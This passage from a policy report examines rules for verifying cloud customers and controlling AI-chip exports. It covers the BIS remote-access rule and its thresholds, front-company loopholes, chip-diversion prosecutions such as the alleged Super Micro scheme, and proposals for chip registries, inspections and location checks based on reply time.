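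For both figures, Commerce assumed that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. At its peak, PurpleUrchin alone could open 1,000 GitHub accounts in less than six hours. A large cloud that opened a million foreign accounts a year and checked each by hand would spend $39 million, more than a fifth of the highest estimate for the whole industry.

Small providers would pay more per customer because they must do the paperwork however few customers they have. By Commerce's lowest estimates, updating the identity program and certifying it every year would cost a provider $6,601. The table adds $39 for each check but excludes the cost of setting up the program and learning the rules, which Commerce put at about $11,000.

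| New foreign accounts a year | Yearly paperwork | Identity checks | Total per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,601 | $3,900 | $105 |
| 1,000 | $6,601 | $39,000 | $46 |
| 100,000 | $6,601 | $3.9 million | $39 |

The paperwork would probably cost a large company more than this, but not a thousand times more. Commerce considered exempting small providers but decided against it, because attackers could rent from the exempt ones. The rule would let American resellers adopt their supplier's identity program instead of designing their own, though they would still have to check their own customers.

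A more basic objection is that the hackers the government worries about most know how to get past an identity check. Commerce answers partly that the checks also serve investigators, who need records of who rented a server and how they paid. Even a customer who gives a false name leaves a payment trail and a list of internet addresses. PurpleUrchin operated for more than three years, and a foreign group that needs thousands of accounts would find it much harder to give a convincing identity for each than to solve a CAPTCHA.

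It is harder to judge how much the records would add. Commerce believed many providers already collect the basic information, so investigators would gain most from small providers and foreign resellers that currently keep little. The rule's legal basis is now weakest for the resellers. Commerce also admitted it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, and gave no count of investigations that had failed because a provider didn't know its customer. The argument for better records is reasonable, but the government has published little evidence of how often they would change the outcome of an investigation.

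Privacy is a stronger objection to checking everybody than to checking a few large customers. A provider that verifies a million people may hold a million passport copies, which are valuable to criminals who trade in stolen identities. Commerce would require providers to protect the records and limit access to staff who need them, and would let providers keep a description of a document instead of a copy. But these precautions can fail, and a customer can't replace a leaked date of birth as easily as a card number. People abroad with good reason to hide their names, such as dissidents who run a website their government dislikes, could also no longer rent anonymously from an American provider.

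Some commenters in 2021 warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, especially if the Secretary could suddenly restrict their accounts. The 2021 order already required the Secretary to consider competitive harm to American providers before choosing a measure, and Commerce kept that requirement in its proposal. GPUs are currently sold out in much of the market, so customers who need them have fewer providers to move to, though that may not last. Ordinary servers are available from many providers.

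The industry also objected to the AI reporting duty. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. Providers would then not have to inspect customers' work, which many customers would refuse to allow, but a dishonest customer could avoid a report by lying. Without inspecting the work, a provider could still compare the statement with its billing records, since a customer who claims to be running a small chatbot has no obvious need for 5,000 connected GPUs. The i2Coalition also asked for clearer guidance on how to qualify for the exemption, which providers would need before they could decide whether an abuse program was cheaper than an identity program.

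### Identity laws in India and China

India requires cloud providers to identify their customers regardless of nationality. In April 2022, CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, directed data centers, cloud providers and VPN services to record customers' validated names, addresses and phone numbers. They must also record why customers want the service and, for companies, who owns them. Providers must keep this information for at least five years after a customer leaves, compared with two years in the American proposal.

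The clearest effect so far is that some companies left. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022 because they did not want to keep such records. ExpressVPN still offered Indian internet addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain, so customers could keep using it outside the reach of the directions. This only partly supports the warning about lost business, because VPN companies sell privacy and can move a few servers cheaply, while a GPU cloud cannot easily move a data center and most of its customers don't choose it for anonymity.

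China has gone further. Its Cybersecurity Law has required real names for many internet services since 2017, and its law against telecom and online fraud has explicitly extended that duty to cloud services and server hosting since December 2022. Providers must refuse customers who won't identify themselves. China can also check names against a national ID system that covers almost all its citizens, whereas an American provider would have to deal with documents from nearly every country.

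Neither country appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of these rules on fraudulent cloud rentals. Counts of reported attacks wouldn't show the effect in India, because the same directions require organizations to report incidents within six hours, which could raise the count even if attacks became rarer. China's 2022 law also forbids people to sell, rent out or lend their phone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts, presumably because people were doing so. China checks everyone, so it doesn't have to decide who is foreign, but a customer who borrows a willing person's account can still pass the check.

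## Export rules on renting chips to foreign-owned customers

A narrower American rule on computing customers is already in force while the 2024 identity proposal is still pending. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed an export license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know the data center will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. Whether a license is needed depends mainly on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which front companies are set up to hide.

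### Why renting was legal when buying was not

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and also restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data center in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules don't cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein. Exporting means sending hardware, software or technology abroad, whereas a cloud customer only sends in data and gets results back.

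For AI work, a buyer mostly wants those results. A Chinese company barred from buying 1,000 H100s for $50 million could rent them at $3 per GPU-hour, or about $2.2 million a month, and keep any model it trained.

BIS narrowed this gap slightly in May 2025 with guidance on spotting suspicious chip orders. It advised sellers to check where a new customer's parent company is based and whether the data center has enough power and cooling to run the chips. In a policy statement on renting issued the same day, BIS warned that sellers may need a license if they know that a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Compute Law Blog describes the warning more broadly, saying that giving restricted users remote access can trigger a license requirement. The warning generally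 would not have covered a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot, and sellers usually find it harder to learn what a customer will use the chips for than where the customer is based.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close the gap by letting the Commerce Department control remote access the same way it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

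Without the Act, BIS has to regulate renting indirectly, through the chips. Under the export regulations, a "transfer" within a foreign country includes a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item stays in place. If a Malaysian data center stops renting 1,000 GPUs to a local bank and rents them to a Chinese AI company instead, BIS can treat the change as a transfer that needs a license. This legal basis is less secure than the Act would be, because a company that challenged the rule could argue that BIS is regulating a service it has twice said it doesn't control.

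### What the rule requires

The rule (Federal Register document 2026-23529) requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary that rents GPUs in Norway, but not a Norwegian company that rents them in the same building.

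The rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where other documents use "AI", because a recent executive order changed the term. The rule therefore covers ordinary AI chips and isn't limited to systems more capable than people.

#### What counts as knowledge

In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. A data center that sees a Beijing billing address and asks no questions could therefore have knowledge, while one that asks sensible questions and gets false but convincing answers probably doesn't.

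The rule also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the covered countries. This is broader than the test for a license. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singaporean tenant, the data center should find out, but it could still be unsure whether it needs a license, because a minority investor is not normally a parent company.

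#### Linked sites and later changes

A customer's chips at linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading them over several linked buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a Chinese-owned customer has 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies. Without the link, each site would count separately, at only about 6.3 million. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve covered customers from the rest.

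The license requirement can also apply long after the chips were exported. If a data center begins serving covered customers above the threshold, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase, so a buyer of an existing data center needs to know who its tenants are. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small a share of the equipment's value they make up.

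Data centers that served covered customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions." An application alone doesn't seem to be enough, so an operator with a multiyear contract could have to suspend it if BIS is slow to decide. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether such arrangements were legal before November contestable. The opinions from 2009 and 2014 give operators a reasonable argument that the arrangements were legal.

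#### The exception for recommender systems

Customers can rent chips without a license for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

The exception preserves a large and mostly harmless business, but it is hard to police. A social media company could rent 5,000 GPUs for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. Billing records may show that a customer is training a model but not which kind, because both can keep many connected GPUs busy for weeks. A data center that doesn't inspect the work would rely heavily on what the customer says.

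#### What falls outside the rule

The rule concerns data centers abroad, because renting out a chip that has never left the United States is not an export. A Chinese company can therefore apparently rent 1,000 GPUs in Virginia without a license under this rule. The 2024 proposal would at least make the American provider verify that customer's identity.

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the rule's threshold or definitions. The same document adds license requirements for chip shipments to five countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

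### How many GPUs make 12 million TPP

Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. Renting that many at $3 per GPU-hour costs about $55,000 a day, or $20 million a year. A student or small startup would spend far less than this, but an AI company training its own models could easily spend more.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The B300's TPP is highest in the 4-bit format. Nvidia rates each B300 in an eight-GPU server at about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 54,000.

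| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Eight-GPU servers | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3 an hour | 15,800 | About 760 | 95 | $55,000 |
| B300 at $10.85 an hour | 54,000 | About 222 | 28 | $58,000 |

The two rents are close because the market price per unit of TPP is similar for both chips. But a customer who trains models using 16-bit numbers would get about a third less useful work from 222 B300s than from 760 H100s, because the B300's TPP is based on its speed at 4 bits.

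A tenant with 750 H100s stays just below the threshold however long the rental lasts, because TPP does not account for time. Those chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% of their top speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A tenant with 750 H100s could use that many GPU-hours in about five months. The rule would therefore slow a patient customer but might not prevent it from training a capable model.

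It is less clear how a data center should count computing rented to several customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for "companies" from the covered countries, which suggests a combined total, while the Wiley Rein analysis refers to computing for a single entity. Ten unrelated Chinese companies each renting 100 H100s at one site would together exceed the threshold, though none would come near it alone. Morrison Foerster lists the counting method as a key issue for the industry's comments.

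### A tenant whose parent is unclear

Suppose a company in Singapore, founded eight months ago, asks to rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center for a year. At $3 an hour per chip, the contract is worth about $26 million. The company's website describes an AI research business, and its application names a Singaporean holding company as the owner.

The order comes to 15.8 million TPP, so it would need a license if the tenant's parent company were Chinese. An order for only 100 GPUs would be well below the threshold on its own, but the data center would still have to consider its other customers.

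It then asks where the tenant and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and traces the owners through company registers, much as a bank would. In this example, the holding company belongs to an investment fund in a country that doesn't publish owners' names. The tenant says that a Singaporean businesswoman controls the fund.

The data center also checks these names against the Entity List and other government lists. BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, according to the federal notices collected alongside PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). BIS has suspended a rule that would extend these restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies until January 10, 2027. Until then, a tenant owned by a listed company might not be restricted itself, so checking only the tenant's name isn't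 enough.

So far nothing shows that the parent is Chinese, but a new company with an opaque owner wants to spend $26 million. The data center can ask for the fund's accounts and find out where the first payment will come from. It can also ask who negotiated the contract, whose engineers will log in and what they plan to train. If the answers point to a Chinese parent, it can refuse the order, offer a smaller number of GPUs, or apply for a license, which BIS may grant because it reviews applications case by case. If the tenant won't answer, signing anyway would be risky because BIS could later infer knowledge from the data center's decision to stop asking.

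If the answers are convincing, the data center will probably sign. It can prohibit the tenant from giving access to covered companies and require notice of any change in ownership. It should also keep checking who uses the machines, since a new owner or customer could create a license requirement during the year.

#### Where a front company gets through

The businesswoman may be a stand-in for a Chinese company that supplies the money and gives the orders. The data center could check every document and find nothing wrong, because the tenant really is registered in Singapore, its director works there, and the fund's documents name the businesswoman as the person in control.

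The money and the people using the machines are more likely to expose the tenant. A fund with no other business has to get $26 million from somewhere, and engineers employed by the hidden parent may ask for access. But the payment may come from an ordinary Singaporean bank account, and a data center sees the network address someone connects from, not who employs them. If the data center has asked reasonable questions and has no evidence against the answers, it probably lacks "knowledge" and hasn't broken the rule, even though the Chinese company gets its GPUs.

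The rule still has some use against front companies. The hidden parent has to trust somebody else with a large contract and sensitive work, and the people who lied may face penalties if investigators find them. But setting up a shell company costs very little compared with a $26 million contract.

#### Where an intermediary gets through

A check on a tenant's owners can also miss a Chinese customer when the tenant is honest about who owns it. Suppose the Singaporean company is a real cloud reseller with local founders and a hundred customers, and it rents 800 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company. Those 800 chips require a license because the rule covers indirect access. But the data center was checking for a Chinese parent, and the reseller doesn't have one, so the check would not reveal the Chinese customer.

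The data center operator could ask for a list of the reseller's customers. Resellers have good commercial reasons to refuse, especially if the operator also sells cloud services and might approach those customers itself. Even with a list, the operator would need the reseller's account records to confirm who used which chips. If the reseller rents to a second reseller, which then rents to the Chinese company, the first reseller may not know who used the chips either.

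Elsewhere, BIS has tried to deal with this problem by making the buyer responsible for screening users. In January 2026 it set conditions for shipping some advanced chips to China itself. The Federal Register notice requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The law firm Pillsbury lists those procedures among the end-user information the policy covers. A data center could put a similar condition in a reseller's contract, but it would also need the right to audit the reseller and employees who can carry out the audits.

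### Arguments over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as a "logical extension" of its controls on shipping chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the agency wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around those controls. According to the rule, rented chips could help train models for developing weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. This argument is reasonable, since a model trained on rented chips is as useful to a military as one trained on chips it owns.

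The press release also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to interpret terms such as "linked data centers" and decide on license applications, so its officials may be explaining a text they didn't draft.

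Data-center operators have said less, and the clearest account of their problems comes from law firms that advise the industry. Morrison Foerster urges operators to review their customer checks and contracts, and to consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations. Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) describes the rule as putting pressure on Asian data centers. Operators there may have to give up profitable tenants or wait for licenses, and could lose access to new chips if they misjudge a customer. Careful operators also have to worry that tenants they refuse will go to competitors with looser checks.

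Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about the government's capacity to enforce the rule, compliance costs and the choice of countries. Before the rule was final, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't quantified the computing involved. This will make it hard to tell whether the rule has worked.

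These doubts are strongest when the customer hides its owner. BIS can't easily inspect a data center abroad without the local government's help, and the data center's operator may not know who its customer is. But until November, many Chinese companies had no reason to hide, because they could legally rent in their own names. A large company with auditors, foreign investors and other business in the United States may decide that a secret rental isn't worth the risk. The rule could reduce open rentals considerably even if BIS seldom catches a front company.

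BIS can also threaten a data center's supply of chips, which gives it more leverage than fines alone. Civil penalties can reach $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog, which is about a week's rent at the threshold. The law also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher. An operator with 5,000 GPUs that plans to buy 20,000 more would probably fear losing its supply more than either penalty. The threat matters less to a company that already has all the chips it wants or plans to close once it has been paid.

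BIS also says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia or Singapore could demand ownership records and inspect buildings in its own territory, which BIS usually can't do. Whether they will depends partly on how much business they expect to lose. The rule is too new to show any results.

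### Stolen cards and hijacked accounts

The rule targets customers such as a Chinese AI company that rents 5,000 GPUs and pays on time. Such a customer causes the data center no financial loss. The rule doesn't require the data center to check whether a payment is good or whether the person using an account is its real owner, so it doesn't address stolen payment cards.

Ho's theft from AWS came to about $57,000 a day, enough to rent around 790 H100s at $3 an hour, which is slightly above the threshold. A license requirement still wouldn't have stopped him, because his account appeared to belong to an American game developer and he was a Singaporean acting for himself. Most thefts are also much too small for the rule to matter. Someone who runs 64 H100s on a stolen payment card is using about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold.

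## Checking and tracking purchases of the chips themselves

Companies that sell servers have to catch a fraudulent buyer before delivery, because they can't switch the machines off afterwards. In the largest recent cases, prosecutors say the buyers paid in full and lied about where the servers would go. Congress is close to requiring exporters to check whether advanced chips have been diverted.

### From the order to the data center

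Nvidia sells most of its data-center GPUs to server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Asus. The server maker may sell the servers directly to the company that will run them, or to a distributor that supplies smaller resellers. If the servers pass through two or three companies before reaching the final customer, the server maker may know that customer only as a name on a form.

Before accepting a large order, the seller looks at the buyer's accounts and asks other suppliers whether the buyer pays on time. This credit check helps the seller decide whether to demand payment upfront, but a buyer with plenty of cash may not need credit.

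Sellers of restricted chips also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the company that will use the servers, says where they will be installed and promises not to pass them on to anyone barred from having them. A false statement is useful evidence in court, but the seller needs other information to find out whether it is false.

The seller then checks the names against government lists and looks into who owns the companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security has required chip exporters to look into ownership since its November rule on rented chips. That rule also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the customer is American-owned.

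A delivery address can be more informative than a form, because GPUs need a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of these servers need up to about 10 megawatts before cooling. An ordinary warehouse has room to store that many servers but not enough power to run them. The seller can ask for the site's electricity contract, send its own engineers to install the machines, and check later that they are still there.

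| Step | What the seller can learn | Who sees the final customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia supplies the server maker | Who the server maker is, and sometimes whom it is supplying | Often nobody at Nvidia |
| Credit check | Whether the direct buyer can pay | Only a seller who deals with the final customer |
| End-user statement | Who the buyer claims will use the servers | The last reseller, if the claim is true |
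| Sanctions and ownership screening | Whether the named companies or their owners face restrictions | Nobody, if the buyer gave the wrong name |
| Delivery | Whether the address could run the servers | The carrier and the staff at the site |
| Installation | Whether the machines are running, and where | The engineers who install them |
| Later inspection | Whether the machines are still there | The inspectors, unless the customer only rents them remotely |

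Most of the early checks rely on documents from the buyer. The people who handle the machines later are the most likely to notice a false end user, and they often work for a different company from the one that did those checks.

### Orders that nobody pays for

A criminal can steal servers by ordering them in another company's name. The FBI's March 2023 warning, *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities*, describes criminals who send purchase orders from email addresses that closely resemble a real American company's and sign them with the names of current or former employees. They also supply fake credit references and a forged W-9, the tax form on which an American business gives its taxpayer number. Sellers often then give them 30 or 60 days to pay, known as Net-30 or Net-60 terms.

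The delay lets the criminals place further orders before the seller suspects anything. Suppose a seller ships four $400,000 servers on March 1, with payment due in 30 days, and ten more on March 20. By the time the first invoice falls due on March 31, the seller has already lost $5.6 million in servers. With 60-day terms, it might have shipped a third order before the first missed payment.

According to the FBI, sellers usually discover the fraud when they try to collect the money, or when they contact the real company and learn that it ordered nothing. It advises sellers to call the company's main phone line before shipping, rather than a number in the email. Comparing the delivery address with the company's known offices and data centers would also help, since the criminals have to receive the servers somewhere.

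The FBI lists computer hardware among the goods that criminals have targeted, along with building materials and solar equipment, but doesn't mention GPUs. The recent prosecutions over AI servers concern buyers who paid, so little public evidence shows how often thieves obtain GPUs with forged orders. A $50 million order on credit from a new customer would probably attract too much attention. An order for a single server, or a box of ten H100 cards worth about $300,000, is more plausible because a seller might offer an established company that much credit without involving senior staff.

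New government rules would add little protection here, because the seller bears the loss and so already has good reason to call the company. If the seller discovers the fraud while the servers are in transit, it may get them back.

### Buyers who pay and lie

A seller has much less incentive to question a buyer who pays. Prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have described several schemes in which server makers were paid but allegedly given false information about the end user. The accounts below are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

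#### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore's case concerns the Aperia Group, a set of local technology companies. As Chua reports in *Nvidia chips case* (2026), three Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Another man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to others.

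The charges are defrauding the suppliers and, in some cases, money laundering. Singapore can therefore prosecute a false end-user statement as ordinary fraud, without having to enforce American export law. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, apparently not with any of the suppliers' checks.

The case grew in July 2026, when police announced charges against four companies and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Alan Wei, Aperia's chief executive, now faces 11 charges and allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, in connection with 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the charges are for consenting to false representations, while CNA's *Fifth person charged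 in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that they are for consenting to money laundering by two companies he helped run. If each server held eight GPUs and cost $400,000, the servers would contain more than 7,300 GPUs and be worth about $367 million in total.

#### The Super Micro case

The largest American case involves insiders at the seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, describes charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The announcement doesn't name the company, but press reports identify it as Super Micro.

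Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order the servers. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, while the group prepared false records listing the company as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Over about three weeks in April and May 2025, the group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth.

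At $400,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 servers, or 50,000 GPUs. If all were H100s, they could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, so this one scheme could have supplied enough computing power to train one of the largest AI models.

Super Micro did inspect its customer, but according to prosecutors, the defendants prepared for the inspections by setting up thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. Some stood in a rented warehouse during Super Micro's August 2025 audit, and the defendants later used some of the same copies to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before the inspectors came.

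Even real servers sitting in boxes in that warehouse should have raised questions. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, the low point for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025, an eight-GPU server could earn about $326 a day, so a company that left 1,000 of them in boxes would be giving up about $326,000 a day. Counting the boxes would have shown nothing missing, but an auditor might have learned more by asking why nobody had plugged the servers in.

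Prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, on December 8, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao is a Chinese citizen whose companies include one that develops parts for missile and radar systems. He allegedly used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

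If the new allegations are true, Super Micro's compliance staff correctly identified Megaspeed as a risky customer but didn't stop the sales. They placed a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list that June, but in July Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers, worth roughly $100 million.

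The companies dispute parts of this account. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips. Super Micro, which isn't a defendant, has said that the defendants broke its policies and that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. It is cooperating with investigators.

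Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao remain at large.

#### Other cases

Two smaller prosecutions involved warning signs that an ordinary reviewer might notice. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over GPU exports to China that allegedly went through a company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any real estate. A month later, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million of the money came from China. In both cases, a seller who looked beyond the company certificate to the buyer's business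 and source of funds would have had reason to ask questions.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and planning to ship them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Constantin reports that another California man faces charges over $300 million worth of servers.

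Better customer screening is less useful when the seller's own staff are helping the customers. Besides the charges against Liaw and Chang, Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over forged documents that allegedly concealed server exports to China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). A salesperson who earns commission on an order, or an executive who wants higher revenue, shouldn't be able to override a compliance hold or choose who checks the replacement customer.

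### A registry of chips, and inspections

One proposal is to register advanced chips much as governments register cars. Nvidia or the server maker would record each chip's serial number and first owner with a government agency. Owners would have to report when they sold a chip, moved it to another country or scrapped it.

Each seller has records of its own sales, but nobody can easily follow a chip through the whole supply chain. A registry could reveal that a small company had bought 200 servers from each of five makers, even if no single maker found the order it received strange. A seller who had shipped servers on a forged purchase order could also report them stolen in the registry, and an honest buyer of used hardware could check the serial numbers before paying.

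But the registry would be wrong whenever an owner lied. In the Super Micro case, it would have listed the Southeast Asian company as the owner of every server, as the allegedly false records did. Someone would still have to check the entries against the actual machines.

Inspectors can do that comparison if they test the chips rather than just read the labels. Each of Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs contains a secret key that it can use to sign a message and prove its identity. An inspector could choose a server, have it switched on and request a signed message. A dummy server can't produce one, even if its serial-number sticker looks real.

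Inspectors don't need to test every machine. If a fraction *p* of the servers is missing or fake, and an inspector tests *n* chosen at random from a large group, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the owner has diverted one server in ten, testing 29 gives a 95% chance of finding a fake or missing one. If every server is fake, the first test will reveal it.

Timing matters as much as the number of tests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who is warned can remove incriminating objects. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the Super Micro case strongly supports the point, since the defendants allegedly had time to bring in fake servers.

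Visits are cheap compared with the hardware. Even at $50,000 each, monthly visits to the Southeast Asian company for two years would have cost $1.2 million, or about 0.05% of the $2.5 billion in orders. Getting permission to enter buildings in other countries is harder. A seller can include a right to inspect in its contracts, but might hesitate to use it against its best customers.

### Locating a chip from its reply time

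A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Because the number is new each time, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance, and the signature shows that the answer came from that chip and not another computer.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of total time allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

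maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a company says its servers are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of the company's chips in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 kilometers. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would take more than 17 milliseconds.

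A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network could take 30 milliseconds to deliver a message from Johor, and the chip also needs time to sign it. The checker can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but still needs trusted servers reasonably close to the declared sites. Near a border, the difference in reply times may be too small to tell which country a chip is in. Hanoi is about 130 kilometers from China, so a checker using a server there could rule out China only if the reply took less than about 1.3 milliseconds.

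Tampering with the network can't make a distant chip seem close, because the owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. Somebody could extract a chip's secret key and answer from another computer near the trusted server, but they would have to defeat the chip's hardware security, perhaps separately for each chip. Disconnecting the chips from the internet is far easier, and some honest owners do it for security, so the system has to treat a missing reply as a reason to ask further questions.

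Most failures to reply would have innocent causes, because servers break and owners switch them off. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to reply in a typical month, investigators would have 1,000 chips to explain. Instead of checking each one, they could look for groups of chips that stopped replying together. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted in three weeks would amount to about 10,000 GPUs at H100 prices, and it would be hard to overlook that many chips from one customer failing to reply at the same time.

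### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted.

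The options for this "mechanism" include inspections of facilities, statements by companies and signals that show a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article. The Commerce Department would decide which to use, and its choice could determine whether the law works. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had no trouble supplying false statements or preparing for an inspection. If Commerce accepted statements or inspections as proof, exporters could comply with the new law and still miss a similar scheme.

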